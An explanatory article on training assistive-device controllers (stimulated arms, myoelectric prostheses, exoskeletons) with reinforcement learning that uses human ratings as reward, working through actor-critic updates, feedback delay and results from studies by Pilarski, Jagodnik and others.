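# Human ratings and preferences as the reward for assistive devices, and the idea of human-machine teaming

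## Assistive devices that learn, and why their goal is hard to write down

Powered prostheses, exoskeletons and electrical stimulators for paralysed muscles all depend on a controller, the program that turns sensor readings and the user's commands into motor torques or muscle stimulation. Engineers have usually set the controller's behaviour in advance, with some hand tuning when the user first tries the device. With reinforcement learning, the controller instead adjusts itself by trial and error to collect as much as possible, over time, of a number called the reward. The device learns whatever behaviour produces the most reward, but users want movement that feels natural and comfortable and suits them personally, and nobody has a formula for that. Some researchers therefore let people supply part of the reward, and a few describe the result as human-machine teaming, in which the person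 and the device are partners in a shared task.

### Three kinds of device

A spinal cord injury can leave a person unable to move an arm whose muscles and nerves are mostly intact. Functional electrical stimulation moves the arm by applying current to those nerves or muscles. In *Simplified control of neuromuscular stimulation systems for restoration of reach*, Johnson, Haddix and colleagues (2025) describe a man with an injury high in the neck who fed himself this way. Implanted electrodes detected the movement he intended from his brain activity, and every 50 milliseconds the controller used a table to look up the stimulation that should produce the matching joint angles. The experimenters had filled the table by trying combinations of stimulation and recording where the arm went. The movements were imperfect, partly because the table treated each joint separately, but he could see the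 errors and correct for them. In *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation*, Chandrasekaran, Wandelt and colleagues (2026) worked with a man whose grip was too weak for daily tasks even with stimulation, so he drank from a cup with the help of a motorised brace that bent his fingers.

A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb controlled by electrical signals from the user's remaining muscles. To pick up a cup, the user tenses muscles in what is left of the arm, sensors detect the activity, and the controller closes the artificial hand. But muscle fatigue alters the signals and so makes control less accurate, as Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement*.

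A walking exoskeleton is worn over the body and adds torque to joints that still work. The hip exoskeleton that Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* has a motor for each hip. Its wearers could adjust four timings in each stride: when the forward and backward pushes peak, and when each gives way to the other. The peak torque was 12 newton-metres, about 17% of the peak torque that a person's own muscles produce to extend the hip while walking. The wearer's legs still do most of the work, and their gait changes in response to the help.

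### Why a fixed controller fails

The classic fixed controller is the proportional-derivative controller. In an arm, it compares the current joint angles with the target angles many times a second, and also accounts for how fast the joints are turning. The proportional part pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. The derivative part opposes the joint's motion so that the arm doesn't swing past the target. Constants called gains set how strongly each muscle responds to each of these quantities. A simplified arm with two joints and six muscles has 24 gains.

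Thomas, Branicky and colleagues report in *Application of the Actor-Critic Architecture to Functional Electrical Stimulation Control* that when two of them moved such a controller from a simulated arm to a paralysed person's real arm, the gains often needed retuning. The person had spasticity, an involuntary contraction, in the biceps. A constant pull of this kind leaves the arm resting to one side of its target, where the controller's stimulation of the triceps balances the biceps. The standard remedy is to add a third term to the controller that grows as long as the error persists. In simulation, with the biceps receiving an extra 20% of its maximum stimulation, a controller with that term overshot the target by 23 centimetres on a large reach.

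Weakness causes a different fault. In another of their simulated tests, the triceps received only a fifth of the stimulation set by the controller. The reach began normally because the biceps was pulling the arm towards the target, but then overshot because the triceps was too weak to stop it. Real muscles weaken like this within a session, because disuse can leave them with a larger share of fibres that tire quickly, and electrical stimulation drives them at a higher frequency than a healthy nervous system does.

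An engineer can retune the gains, but only by trial and error on the patient, and the number of gains rises with every muscle and joint added. One person's settings can't simply be reused for another. According to Johnson and colleagues, virtually every approach to stimulating an arm requires some measurement of the user's limb. Exoskeletons have a similar problem. In *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024) judge current computer models of the body too inaccurate to predict how a person will respond to most robotic devices, mainly because the nervous system is hard to simulate.

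### How a controller learns from reward

In one example reach, the shoulder must open from 20 to 90 degrees while the elbow straightens from 90 to 20. The reach lasts two seconds, and the controller acts every 20 milliseconds, a hundred times in all. The *state* is the information the controller has each time it acts: two joint angles, two joint speeds and two target angles. The *action* is a set of six stimulation levels, one per muscle, each between 0 and 1. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

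Thomas and colleagues calculated the reward after each action with a formula that subtracts points for squared error in the joint angles, measured in radians, and for effort, measured as 0.016 times the sum of the squared stimulation levels. At the start of this reach, both joints are 70 degrees from the target, which subtracts about 3 points, while running all six muscles at half strength subtracts 0.024. When both joints are five degrees from the target, the error subtracts only about 0.015, less than the same effort does, so the formula in effect rewards reaching the target first and relaxing the muscles afterwards.

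A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise. A good first move still earns a bad score, since the arm remains far from the target. The learner therefore keeps a *value function*, an estimate of the reward still to come from each state. It learns from the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between that estimate and what the next moment reveals:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the arm's previous and new states, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In the group's settings for the arm, γ is 0.8 per step, so a reward half a second away carries less than 1% of its full weight. If V(s) is −5, r is −1 and V(s′) is −4, then δ = −1 + 0.8 × (−4) + 5 = 0.8, which is positive because the step went better than the estimate implied.

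An *actor-critic* learner has two parts. The actor holds the policy and adds small random variations to its actions. The critic holds the value function and computes δ. When δ is positive, the actor shifts its policy towards the variation it has just tried, and when δ is negative, it shifts away. The critic uses the same δ to correct its own estimates. In simulation, this removed the overshoot caused by the weakened triceps within 200 practice reaches, without an engineer retuning anything. However, with the settings that made learning this fast, the learner became unstable when left running.

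### What the formula leaves out

Only the reward determines what a good reach is in this system. Even the simple formula for error and effort needed the number 0.016, which Thomas and colleagues chose by experiment because it gave what they considered a proper balance. The objective therefore already included human judgement before anyone thought of asking the user.

Some goals are easy enough to code. Holding an eggshell without breaking it is one example, because a sensor can measure grip force and the shell breaks at the same force whoever is holding it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a grip controller in simulation, rewarding it for closing the hand and for keeping the force between a lower and an upper bound. With the controller on, their participant kept his grip on a hollow eggshell below the force limit in 87% of trials, compared with 27% without it.

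Natural movement has no such number. Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues write in *Human-Like Rewards to Train a Reinforcement Learning Controller for Planar Arm Movement* that the ultimate aim of their work on stimulated arms is movement that looks natural and effortless. They argue that people can easily tell whether a movement qualifies, but that programming this quality into a controller would be extremely difficult. Xia and colleagues object to the obvious shortcut of defining "natural" as close to the average healthy movement, because such norms may not fit what people with different impairments need. Their objection seems right, since someone with one weak leg may walk best with a gait that no healthy person would choose.

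Comfort is hard to code as a goal because it has so many sources. *Exoskeleton robotics*, a 2026 review, lists pressure, shear on the skin, stiffness of the attachment and misalignment with the joints, which are only the mechanical sources. Shepherd and Rouse (2020) argue in *Comparing preference of ankle–foot stiffness in below-knee amputees and prosthetists* that socket comfort and trust in one's balance are among the things that dominate the experience of people with a lower-limb prosthesis. They doubt that optimising something easier to measure, such as gait symmetry, would perceptibly improve either.

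Slade and colleagues call it a common misstep to optimise an easier measure in place of the real goal. In their example, the mechanical power an exoskeleton delivers may be correlated with the energy its wearer uses, but the settings that deliver the most power are not the ones that minimise the wearer's energy use. An optimiser pushes the substitute measure to its extreme, where the correlation is likely to break. Balance has no agreed measure to use as a target, and pain and fatigue are difficult to measure directly.

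Schäfer and colleagues point out that even if every relevant factor were known and measurable, how to weight them against each other would remain an open question. Exoskeleton researchers most often minimise energy use, but in *A Biomechanical Comparison of Proportional Electromyography Control to Biological Torque Control*, a 2017 study of a powered hip exoskeleton, wearers did not necessarily prefer the controller under which they used less energy. Some liked the one that made every step feel nearly the same. Findings like this show that something besides energy matters to people, but not what it is. For prosthetic ankles, Clites, Shepherd and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Understanding patient preference in prosthetic ankle stiffness* that the physiological factors behind preference were not yet understood.

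The weight a person gives each goal also changes. Someone out walking may care about speed, stability, pain or appearance, and Slade and colleagues expect the order of these priorities to change when that person is tired or on risky ground. For exoskeleton users with paralysed legs, going faster can conflict with saving energy or putting less load on the crutches. A formula that captured someone's wishes perfectly in the clinic could be wrong on an icy pavement, or a year later.

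Computed rewards are still useful. Jagodnik and colleagues propose using them for what engineers already know is desirable, such as reaching the target, and having a human judge the subtler and more personal qualities. This also saves the person a lot of work, since a learning device may need thousands of practice movements.

### What the person contributes

A person can be involved with a learning device in three ways, and the phrase "human-in-the-loop" does not distinguish between them. The first is to give the device commands. In *Human-in-the-Loop Myoelectric Pattern Recognition Control of an Arm-Support Robot to Improve Reaching*, a program inferred stroke survivors' intended movements from their muscle activity and adjusted the height or force of an arm support to match. The participants controlled the support but did not give the program feedback on whether it had done well.

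Besides commanding where the arm goes, the user can judge the result, which changes how the controller carries out later commands. If a user's stimulated arm reaches the cup as intended but in a series of jerks, repeating the command will not make the next reach smoother, although giving the movement a bad score might.

Researchers can also tune a device without asking the user for an opinion. They record the user's muscle activity or energy use while the device runs and adjust the controller to raise or lower the reading. The same electrical signal from a muscle can serve as a command in one device and as a measure of effort in another. In daily use, one person may give commands, rate the device and be measured all at once, which makes the signals harder to interpret. For example, a stronger muscle signal may mean that the user wants to move faster or that the device is helping too little.

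A clinician can judge a device in place of its user, as can an onlooker who watches the arm move and presses a button, but the choice of judge affects the answer. Shepherd and Rouse had seven people with below-knee amputations walk on an artificial ankle of adjustable stiffness while prosthetists, the specialists who fit artificial limbs, watched. After each walk, the wearers and prosthetists separately indicated whether they wanted the ankle stiffer or softer. The prosthetists preferred ankles 26% stiffer on average than the wearers did, so a controller trained on their answers would have settled on a different stiffness. They were also much less consistent, with judgements that varied by 23% of the preferred stiffness, against 5.6% for the wearers. However, a consistent preference isn't necessarily right about long-term health, and one wearer deferred to a prosthetist for that reason.

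Whoever the judge is, the learning algorithm needs the judgement as a number. The most direct form is a rating, which can be a score or a simple good/bad signal for the movement just seen or felt. In a comparison, the judge only has to say which of two movements or settings was better, and an algorithm infers the values behind the choice. Bodily signals don't require anyone's opinion, but they are again stand-ins for the real goal, and some are slow to measure. For example, estimating energy use from a person's breath takes several minutes for each setting.

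## How a person's rating enters the learning update

A person's judgement, expressed as a number, can replace the computed reward r in the formula for the temporal-difference error, with no change to the rest of an actor-critic learner. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues describe a simulated arm that learned this way from presses of two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. They intended the method for users who want a particular movement, such as zipping up a new backpack, but can't express it in the gestures and settings a prosthesis already has. Jagodnik and colleagues later used ratings to train a similar learner for a simulated paralysed arm.

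### The arm and its muscle signals

The muscle signals came from one able-bodied person with electrodes over the biceps, the triceps and the muscles that bend and straighten the wrist. Every ten seconds, a cue told them to reach, relax or retract the arm. The group made two recordings of about five minutes each, on different days. They played the first in a loop for training and kept the second for testing. The controller had to turn the signals into speeds for a simulated elbow and wrist so that the simulated arm matched the cued pose.

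The state consisted of four numbers: the elbow angle, the wrist angle, the activity of the biceps minus that of the triceps, and the same difference for the two wrist muscles. The action was a pair of motor speeds, each between −1023 and 1023.

The learner converts the four numbers describing the current state into a list, x(s), with about 4.6 million entries. It does this by laying 100 overlapping grids, some coarse and some fine, over the range of possible states and finding which cell of each grid the current state falls in. Exactly 101 entries are 1 at any moment (one for each grid and one that is always on), and the rest are 0. Similar states share most of their cells, so learning in one state carries over to nearby states. Each entry has adjustable weights, and the learner computes its outputs by adding up the weights of the 101 active entries.

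### One update, step by step

The critic has one list of weights, v, and estimates the value of a state as V(s) = v·x(s). The actor has two lists for each joint. One list, w_μ, sets the average action μ, and the other, w_σ, sets σ, the spread of the actions around that average:

μ = w_μ·x(s)  and  σ = exp(w_σ·x(s) + log 1023)

The actor then draws an action a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. All weights start at zero, which sets μ to 0 and σ to 1023 (the motors' top speed), so the arm moves erratically at first.

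After the arm has moved for 5 milliseconds, the learner reads the new state s′ and the reward r, and the critic computes the temporal-difference error δ with a discount γ of 0.99. The reward is 0.5 if the user has just pressed the approval key, −0.5 if they have just pressed the disapproval key, and 0 if they have pressed neither.

Next, the learner has to decide which weights should change. It keeps *eligibility traces*, short-lived records of recent states and actions that can still receive credit or blame. The critic's trace is e_v, and the two formulas for the critic are:

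e_v ← λe_v + x(s)  and  v ← v + α_v δ e_v

Each update multiplies the old trace by λ = 0.3 and adds the currently active cells at full strength. The step size, α_v = 0.1/101, keeps each change small.

The actor's average action has a trace of its own, e_μ, which also records how far each action departed from the average:

e_μ ← λe_μ + (a − μ)x(s)  and  w_μ ← w_μ + α_w δ e_μ

The sign of δ thus decides whether the average moves towards the action just tried or away from it. The step size α_w is 0.01 divided by 101. A last pair of formulas adjusts the spread:

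e_σ ← λe_σ + [(a − μ)²/σ² − 1]x(s)  and  w_σ ← w_σ + α_w δ e_σ

The term in square brackets is negative when the action lay within one standard deviation of the average and positive when it lay further out, so approval narrows the spread after a typical action and widens it after an unusual one.

Suppose that early in training all values are still zero, the elbow's average speed is 0, and the actor draws a speed of 400. The user approves, so δ is 0.5. Ignoring older trace entries, the average speed in this state rises by 0.01 × 0.5 × 400 = 2 units on a scale that runs to 1023. The state's value rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and σ falls from 1023 to about 1019. Because each press changes very little, an accidental press does little harm, but teaching the controller takes many presses.

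### What the training run measured

Learning to control both joints from the start would have been slow, so Pilarski and colleagues divided the training into stages. The learner trained on each joint alone for 100,000 updates while the simulator moved the other joint through the desired motion, and then it controlled both. They found that the stages shortened learning and made the arm easier for a person to teach. One likely reason is that when the learner controls only one joint, a press of the disapproval key can't penalize the wrong joint's movement.

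The run with human ratings lasted 300,000 updates. At 5 milliseconds each, that is 25 minutes of recorded muscle signals, but the run took less than ten minutes of the user's time. Either the simulation ran faster than real time or the user attended to only part of the run.

For comparison, the group trained the same learner with an automated reward of 1 whenever both joints were within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their targets and −0.5 otherwise. That run lasted 750,000 updates, or a little over an hour of recorded signals. The group then switched learning off and tested both controllers on a recording from a different day. Both kept the joints on target for most of the test.

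The two run lengths aren't evidence that people teach faster than formulas, because Pilarski and colleagues fixed both beforehand. They plotted joint angles from each controller but reported no average error and no automated run stopped at 300,000 updates. The human-trained arm also settled slightly too high or too low in some poses. The researchers attribute these offsets largely to the user accepting those positions as close enough. Further human training made the poses steadier.

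A more serious limit is that the user saw the target pose drawn over the arm's actual pose. The key presses therefore reflected a distance that a formula also computed. The run shows that occasional presses can replace such a formula, but it did not test whether they can also convey natural movement or comfort.

Nobody with an amputation took part, and the reported runs used no physical arm. The muscle signals were recordings, so they could not change in response to the arm's movements. A person wearing a prosthesis that moves wrongly will tense different muscles to correct it, so the signals would shift during learning. Pilarski and colleagues expected this to help, because users would produce more consistent signals with practice.

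### When the press comes late

People need time to see a movement, judge it and press a key. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the usual delay at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The figures below show what this delay means for a learner that updates every 5 milliseconds. They are calculated from Pilarski and colleagues' settings and are not results of their experiment.

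A press that comes 0.6 seconds after the movement it refers to is 120 updates late. With λ at 0.3, an action keeps 30% of its eligibility after one update, 9% after two and less than 0.25% after five, so the trace is effectively gone within 25 milliseconds. When the press arrives, the credit goes to whatever the arm is doing at that moment, and the movement the user liked gets none of it directly.

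Credit can still reach earlier behaviour through the critic. The press raises the value of the state in which it arrives. The next time the arm moves into that state, δ is positive even without a press, so the actions that led there gain credit and the value of the preceding state rises. Over many repetitions the value spreads to earlier states, multiplied by the discount for each update it moves back. With a discount of 0.99, 0.99¹²⁰ of the value, about 0.30, remains 120 updates back.

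The delay does little harm when poses are steady. Each pose in the recordings lasted ten seconds, or 2,000 updates, so the arm is usually still holding the pose that deserved approval when the user presses the key 0.6 seconds later. If the user is equally likely to form a judgement at any moment of the pose, the press falls within that pose 94% of the time.

A fast movement, however, such as a half-second reach, is over before the press arrives, so the press rewards the arm for resting at the end. The critic will pass some value back to the states along the way, but this trains the actor to reach the end, not to move smoothly. Since Pilarski and colleagues' state did not include joint speeds, a smooth reach and a jerky one would give the critic much the same input wherever they passed through the same angles with the same muscle signals. If their simulation did run at two and a half times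 real speed, to fit 25 minutes into ten, a press 0.6 seconds late would be 300 updates late, with only 5% of the value left.

The group knew that people respond in seconds while the learner updates in milliseconds, and added a rule to bridge the gap. After a press, the reward at each update is a fraction of the previous one, plus any new press r_h:

r(t+1) = 0.01 r(t) + r_h

As printed, this rule barely extends the effect of a press. A reward of 0.5 becomes 0.005 at the next update and 0.00005 at the one after. Yet the group reported that without the rule, δ stayed high and the actor failed to settle on an accurate policy. An extra 1% seems too small to make that difference. This is a guess, but 0.01 may have been the fraction lost at each update rather than the fraction kept, in which case the reward would last for a second or more. Either way, the rule spreads the reward over actions that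 come after the press, even though the person was rewarding actions that came before it.

Other learners apply each rating to earlier actions instead. COACH, from MacGlashan and colleagues, acts every 33 milliseconds. It gives full credit for each press to the action six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier, and a trace reduces the credit by 5% for each step before that, so an action 0.6 seconds before the press would still get about half. TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, shares each press among all the actions in a window, for example from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

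However, a long trace spreads each rating over many actions. To keep half an action's eligibility after 120 updates, Pilarski and colleagues would have needed a λ of about 0.994. Each press would then have credited well over a hundred actions, many of them unrelated to the judgement, and the learner would have needed more presses to average out the errors.

Shifting the rating back by a fixed time avoids this blur if the time is right. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, had people rate game-playing programs by moving a mouse pointer, and shifted the ratings by one second for two search games and two seconds for bowling. They chose these values by trying the games themselves. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also lists pausing the learner at every step until the person answers, which is possible in a game but not with an arm in mid-reach.

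An approximate correction for feedback delay is much better than none. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) reports that a learner that treated delayed feedback as immediate could do worse than one that received no feedback, while a learner that assumed a range of delays succeeded even when that range was wrong.

Reaction time is only part of the delay, though. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) studied people who supervise a program and take over when it errs. Some of them saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the program would recover, and the program learned less from late takeovers about how to avoid the mistake. Someone judging a reach may well also wait until the hand has arrived. A fixed time shift would not correct for that wait, because its length depends on the movement.

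### Ratings alongside an automated reward

Pilarski and colleagues used either the automated reward or the human one. Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) also tried the sum of the two in *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*. One joint of a small humanoid robot's left arm had to follow a repeating movement of its right arm, guided by muscle signals from a band on the user's forearm. The learner was nearly the same as in the earlier work, but it updated only about 33 times a second, making 40,000 updates in about 20 minutes.

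Human ratings alone gave the largest error. In simulation, adding them to a simple automated reward for being on target gave a smaller error than the automated reward alone. The evidence is thin because only one person supplied the live muscle signals and several conditions had only a few runs. Steering the robot while rating it also demanded a lot of that person's attention. Mathewson and Pilarski suspected that the ratings were noisy and that the reward-spreading rule, which they had copied along with its factor of 0.01, may have introduced errors.

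Their measure also favoured the automated reward, because both were based on the distance from a known target angle. A human judge could therefore add only guidance on the way there. In simulation, an automated reward that decreased with distance from the target did better than a simple one based only on being on target. The two authors thought that the benefit of human feedback might depend on how much information the automated reward already provides.

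Human ratings help more when the automated reward is rare. In Zhang and colleagues' search games, the program earned points only for finding a treasure or catching an opponent, and lost a point at every step until then. Fifty untrained people each added ratings for ten minutes, and the programs' success rates rose by up to 30 percentage points over learning from the game's reward alone. A model fitted to each person's ratings then supplied the reward in that person's place for ten more minutes.

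Adding a person's ratings to the automated reward changes the learner's objective if the ratings favour behaviour that the automated reward does not. If the ratings are inconsistent, the objective keeps changing. Mathewson and Pilarski suggested potential-based reward shaping as a remedy. In its simplest form, this method gives every state a score φ and adds φ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′. The learner loses whatever it gained by entering a high-scoring state when it leaves, so the extra reward can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

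A method that guarantees the ratings can't change the best policy would suit a user who only wants the device to learn faster. But if the automated reward leaves out comfort or natural movement, the ratings can't add those qualities to that policy. Changing the objective is often the reason for asking users of assistive devices for ratings.

The third arrangement is to learn from one source first and then the other. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of doing this in a game where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They took models of the ratings given by two trainers, one typical and one the best of 19, and used each model to help a second learner that received an automated reward of −1 for every step before the goal.

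The best method added the predicted rating to each action's estimated value only when choosing an action, and left the learning update unchanged. It multiplied the influence of the ratings by 0.98 after every attempt, which halves it about every 34 attempts. Adding the predicted rating to the reward with the same fading weight also beat learning from the automated reward alone. Turning the ratings into a potential had very little effect. Knox and Stone inferred that people's ratings mostly reflect which action is better in a given situation, and hardly reflect whether the situation itself is good.

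A later paper, *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, again found that using a person's ratings to guide the choice of action works better than using them to change the learning update. It also let the system learn from the ratings and the task's reward at the same time, so a trainer could step in whenever learning went wrong.

Knox and Stone designed the human influence to fade because the automated reward in their game was by definition the true goal, and the person was a fast but fallible guide to it. If a prosthesis user judges what the reward formula leaves out, as Jagodnik and colleagues propose, the user's ratings are closer to the true goal and the formula is closer to a fallible guide. That is a reason to use the automated reward first and the ratings last, or to add the two together without ever fading the ratings. Newer prosthesis research has moved towards adjusting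 the controller at a late stage, although not necessarily with ratings. *Fine-tuning Myoelectric Control through Reinforcement Learning in a Game Environment* (2024) starts with a controller that has learned from labelled muscle recordings, then improves it by reinforcement learning.

### When the ratings change

A controller that learns from its user should adapt when the user's wishes change, and the spread σ gives it a way to do so. In Pilarski and colleagues' human-trained run, σ fell from 1023 as the rewards became more predictable, reaching about 1 in the relaxed pose, below 200 in the reaching pose and below 400 in the retracted pose. If the user later stops approving of a familiar movement, or starts to punish it, the rewards no longer match the critic's estimates. The group expected σ to rise again, so that the arm would try other movements and find one the user now prefers. They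 thought this could let a prosthesis adapt to small daily changes in the body and the device without a clinic visit.

The formula for σ does not guarantee this rise. The square bracket averages to zero over the actor's random draws, so a change in reward that affects all actions alike pushes σ up about as much as down. For σ to rise steadily, unusual actions must do better than usual ones, which happens if the user punishes the habitual movement and approves of departures from it. If σ has already shrunk to 1 on a scale of 1023, the arm makes almost no departures for the user to approve of, so the change may take a long time to start.

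Pilarski and colleagues warned that if a person rates erratically for long enough, the same mechanism may increase the spread, σ, and spoil a policy that was already good. Random presses push σ both up and down, but when σ is at its minimum it can only rise. Each press also shifts the average action in an arbitrary direction. On a wearable device, this would show up as jitter. The group reported no run in which the user changed their mind or rated badly, so both the benefit and the harm are predictions.

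The learner also treats a satisfied user who has stopped pressing keys the same as one who has withdrawn approval, because no press counts as a reward of zero. The critic learns from zeros as it does from any other reward. With the paper's settings, if the arm holds one pose and nobody presses a key, the pose's estimated value halves about every two and a half seconds of recorded signal.

The simplest protection is to stop learning after a training period. Pilarski and colleagues considered this, but a frozen controller can't adapt, so they preferred to look for a way to keep the reward consistent while the user is inactive. Zhang and colleagues' model of the rater is one such method, but any inconsistency in the ratings carries over into the model. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the ratings from those fifty people and found that the same person often gave very different scores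 to similar behaviour. They suggest that people reward a program for trying at first and later expect it to succeed.

To account for shifts in a person's standard, Ji and Chen compared each rating only with others from the same five seconds, when the standard had probably not changed, and ignored small differences. With good raters, this produced a better reward model than fitting the scores directly. To get reliable results from everyone, they had to combine all the raters' models into a consensus, which is of limited use for a prosthesis that has to suit one person.

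## Ratings tested on a simulated paralysed arm

Pilarski and colleagues' simulated arm had a motor at each joint, so the learner had only two speeds to choose. An arm moved by muscle stimulation is harder to control because the learner has to set six muscles at once, many combinations of stimulation produce the same posture, and two of the muscles pull on both joints. Jagodnik and colleagues tested whether a single score for each reach could train a controller for such an arm. In 2016 they used a computer program to score the reaches, because the experiments needed many thousands of scores. Jagodnik, Thomas and colleagues (2017) then had ten people give the scores in *Training an Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Controller for Arm Movement Using Human-Generated Rewards*.

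### The arm, the starting controller and the reward

The simulated arm moves in a horizontal plane, as if on a frictionless table. Its shoulder and elbow can each turn between 20 and 90 degrees. Three of its six muscles bend the joints and the other three straighten them. The group halved the strength of the three bending muscles to imitate the wasting that follows paralysis. The practice reaches again lasted two seconds, or 100 steps of 20 milliseconds. A reach succeeded if the hand stayed within 7.5 centimetres of the target for at least the last tenth of a second.

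A learner that started from scratch did poorly on this arm, so the group first trained the actor, a small neural network, to reproduce the stimulation a proportional-derivative controller would give in each state. They then trained the critic to estimate values while keeping the actor fixed. The copied controller did not account for the weakened muscles and succeeded in only 40% of the 2017 training reaches.

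The reward had two parts:

r_total = r_automated + ν × rating

r_automated = −0.016 Σu² − d

Here u is the set of six stimulation levels and d is the distance in metres between the hand and the target. The rating affects the reward only at the last of the 100 steps. Its weight, ν, was 20 in the study with human judges. The group chose this value after preliminary runs so that ratings would substantially change the arm's behaviour while it still learned the basics from the automated reward.

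### What a single rating is worth

A rating of +2 adds 20 × 2 = 40 points at the last step. The automated reward changes the score much less at each step. It subtracts 0.32 + 0.024 = 0.344 points when the hand is 32 centimetres from the target (the average starting distance in the 2017 training set) and all six muscles are at half strength. At that rate, an arm that never moved would lose about 34 points over the whole reach.

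However, the discount of 0.8 per step, which follows from the 2016 study's time constant of 0.1 seconds, quickly shrinks the value of the 40 points. They are worth only 13 points at 0.1 seconds before the end of the reach, 4.3 at 0.2 seconds, 0.15 at half a second and less than 0.001 at a full second. The trained arms typically settled on the target after about one second, so this suggests that the rating had almost no influence on how the hand got there.

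It could still have had some, because the state does not include elapsed time, so the critic receives the same input from a hand resting on the target whether one second has passed or two. Suppose the hand rests there for the last 50 steps and then earns 40 points, an average of 0.8 per step. The critic then settles on a value of about 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4 for that state. Arriving at the target is therefore worth about 4 points whenever it happens, and the actions just before arrival also gain value. The group did not report these figures, which follow from the published settings and ignore the small automated reward.

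### A computer program as the judge

In 2016, the program gave each reach one of five scores, which Jagodnik and colleagues called pseudo-human rewards. In the table, overshoot means the hand's greatest distance from the target after first entering the 7.5-centimetre target zone.

| Score | What the hand did |
|---|---|
| +2 | Finished on target, having stayed there for at least 0.1 seconds, with less than 10 cm of overshoot |
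| +1 | Finished on target in the same way, but with more overshoot |
| 0 | Anything not covered by the other rows, such as never entering the target zone |
| −1 | Entered the target zone but left it, with less than 20 cm of overshoot |
| −2 | Failed to finish on target, with more than 20 cm of overshoot |

The group designed the rule so that all five scores would occur during training, and did not claim that people judge reaches this way. Oddly, the rule scores a hand that never gets to the target higher than one that gets there and drifts out again. The automated reward counteracts this by penalising distance at every step.

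One experiment compared types of reward over 500 practice reaches covering ten different movements. The automated reward alone produced no improvement. Adding a score at the end of each reach gave significantly more successes than the automated reward alone (p = 0.04), but the end score by itself did not. A small reward of 0.1 for every step the hand spent in the target zone gave the best results, and was the only reward with which the arm settled faster than under the proportional-derivative controller. However, a human judge could not provide this reward, because it requires scoring 50 times a second.

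The group varied how often it gave this small reward, from every step to once per reach. The arm practised a single large movement of 79 centimetres. In the group's fitted curve, success fell from about 61% with a reward at every step to about 46% with one at every second step, then levelled off near 40%. The improvement between the first and last hundred reaches shrank more gradually, from about 42 percentage points to about 12. Because each reward stayed at 0.1, a learner rewarded half as often could collect only half as much in total. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of rarer rewards from the effect of less total reward. Most of the spacings also had only one run.

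The group trained controllers on sets of 10 to 500 different movements, always for 500 reaches in total, and found that the variety made no significant difference. They took this as a sign that the learner would cope with the changing reaches of daily life. But these runs used a reward at every step, so they don't show that controllers learn varied movements equally well from one score per reach.

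The last experiment ran for 4,000 reaches across 50 different movements, a little over two hours of simulated movement. In the final hundred reaches, controllers that received the end score as well as the automated reward succeeded 94.0% of the time, compared with 69.6% for those that received only the automated reward. They also settled on the target in 0.96 seconds instead of 1.19, and the hand generally took a straighter path with less overshoot. Neither kind of controller became unstable, although Thomas and colleagues' fast-learning settings had caused instability in earlier work.

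The comparison gives the end score an advantage, because its two positive values go to exactly the reaches that count as successes. The group trained one set of controllers on the criterion it later used to measure them, and the other only on distance and effort. The result shows that a learner can make good use of one score per reach, but not whether people's scores would contain the same information.

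### Ten people judge an animation

The ten judges in Jagodnik and colleagues' 2017 study were under 40 and had no neurological impairment that affected their hands. Each watched an animated arm on a screen, with one dot for the hand and another for the target, and clicked a score from −2 (very poor) to +2 (very good) after every reach. In preliminary runs, controllers had learned better with five rating levels than with three, and about as well with seven as with five. The judges received suggested criteria but could use their own.

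Each session had 500 reaches and took about an hour. Each person completed five sessions, and their controller kept what it had learned from one session to the next, so it learned from 2,500 ratings by that person alone. For comparison, the group trained ten controllers with pseudo-human scores and ten with the automated reward alone.

The set-up removed the problem of reaction time. Judges had four seconds between reaches to give a score, and the learner applied it to the last step of the reach just finished, however long the judge took to click. This is a reasonable way to collect ratings in a simulation, but an arm in daily use would often have started its next movement before the judge responded.

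The group fitted a straight line to the human-trained controllers' success rates. It starts at 64.1% and rises by 4.1 percentage points per session, reaching about 85% in the fifth. The ratings don't account for the whole rise, because controllers also improved with the automated reward alone. The ratings' contribution is the difference between the two sets of controllers, and by the last hundred reaches of the fifth session, the human-trained ones were clearly ahead (p = 0.0001).

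The paper is inconsistent about when this lead began. Its results section reports a significant advantage from the second session (p = 0.03), but its discussion describes the advantage as substantial only from the third. For a user, the difference would be about an hour of rating. The pseudo-human scores produced a clear lead by the second session and a somewhat faster rise overall, although some earlier research on other tasks had found faster learning with human ratings than with computed rewards.

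The group then switched off learning and gave the controllers 500 new reaches.

| Controller | Success | Average time to settle on target | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with human ratings | 98.26% | 1.01 s | 12.83 cm |
| Trained with pseudo-human scores | 99.20% | 0.95 s | 11.58 cm |
| Fixed proportional-derivative | 43.0% | 1.36 s | 12.88 cm |

The test rates are well above the 85% that the fitted line gives for the last training session, probably because the controllers no longer added random variations to their actions. Controllers trained with pseudo-human scores did better than those trained with human ratings on all three measures (p = 0.03 for each), but the differences are small enough that most users probably wouldn't notice them.

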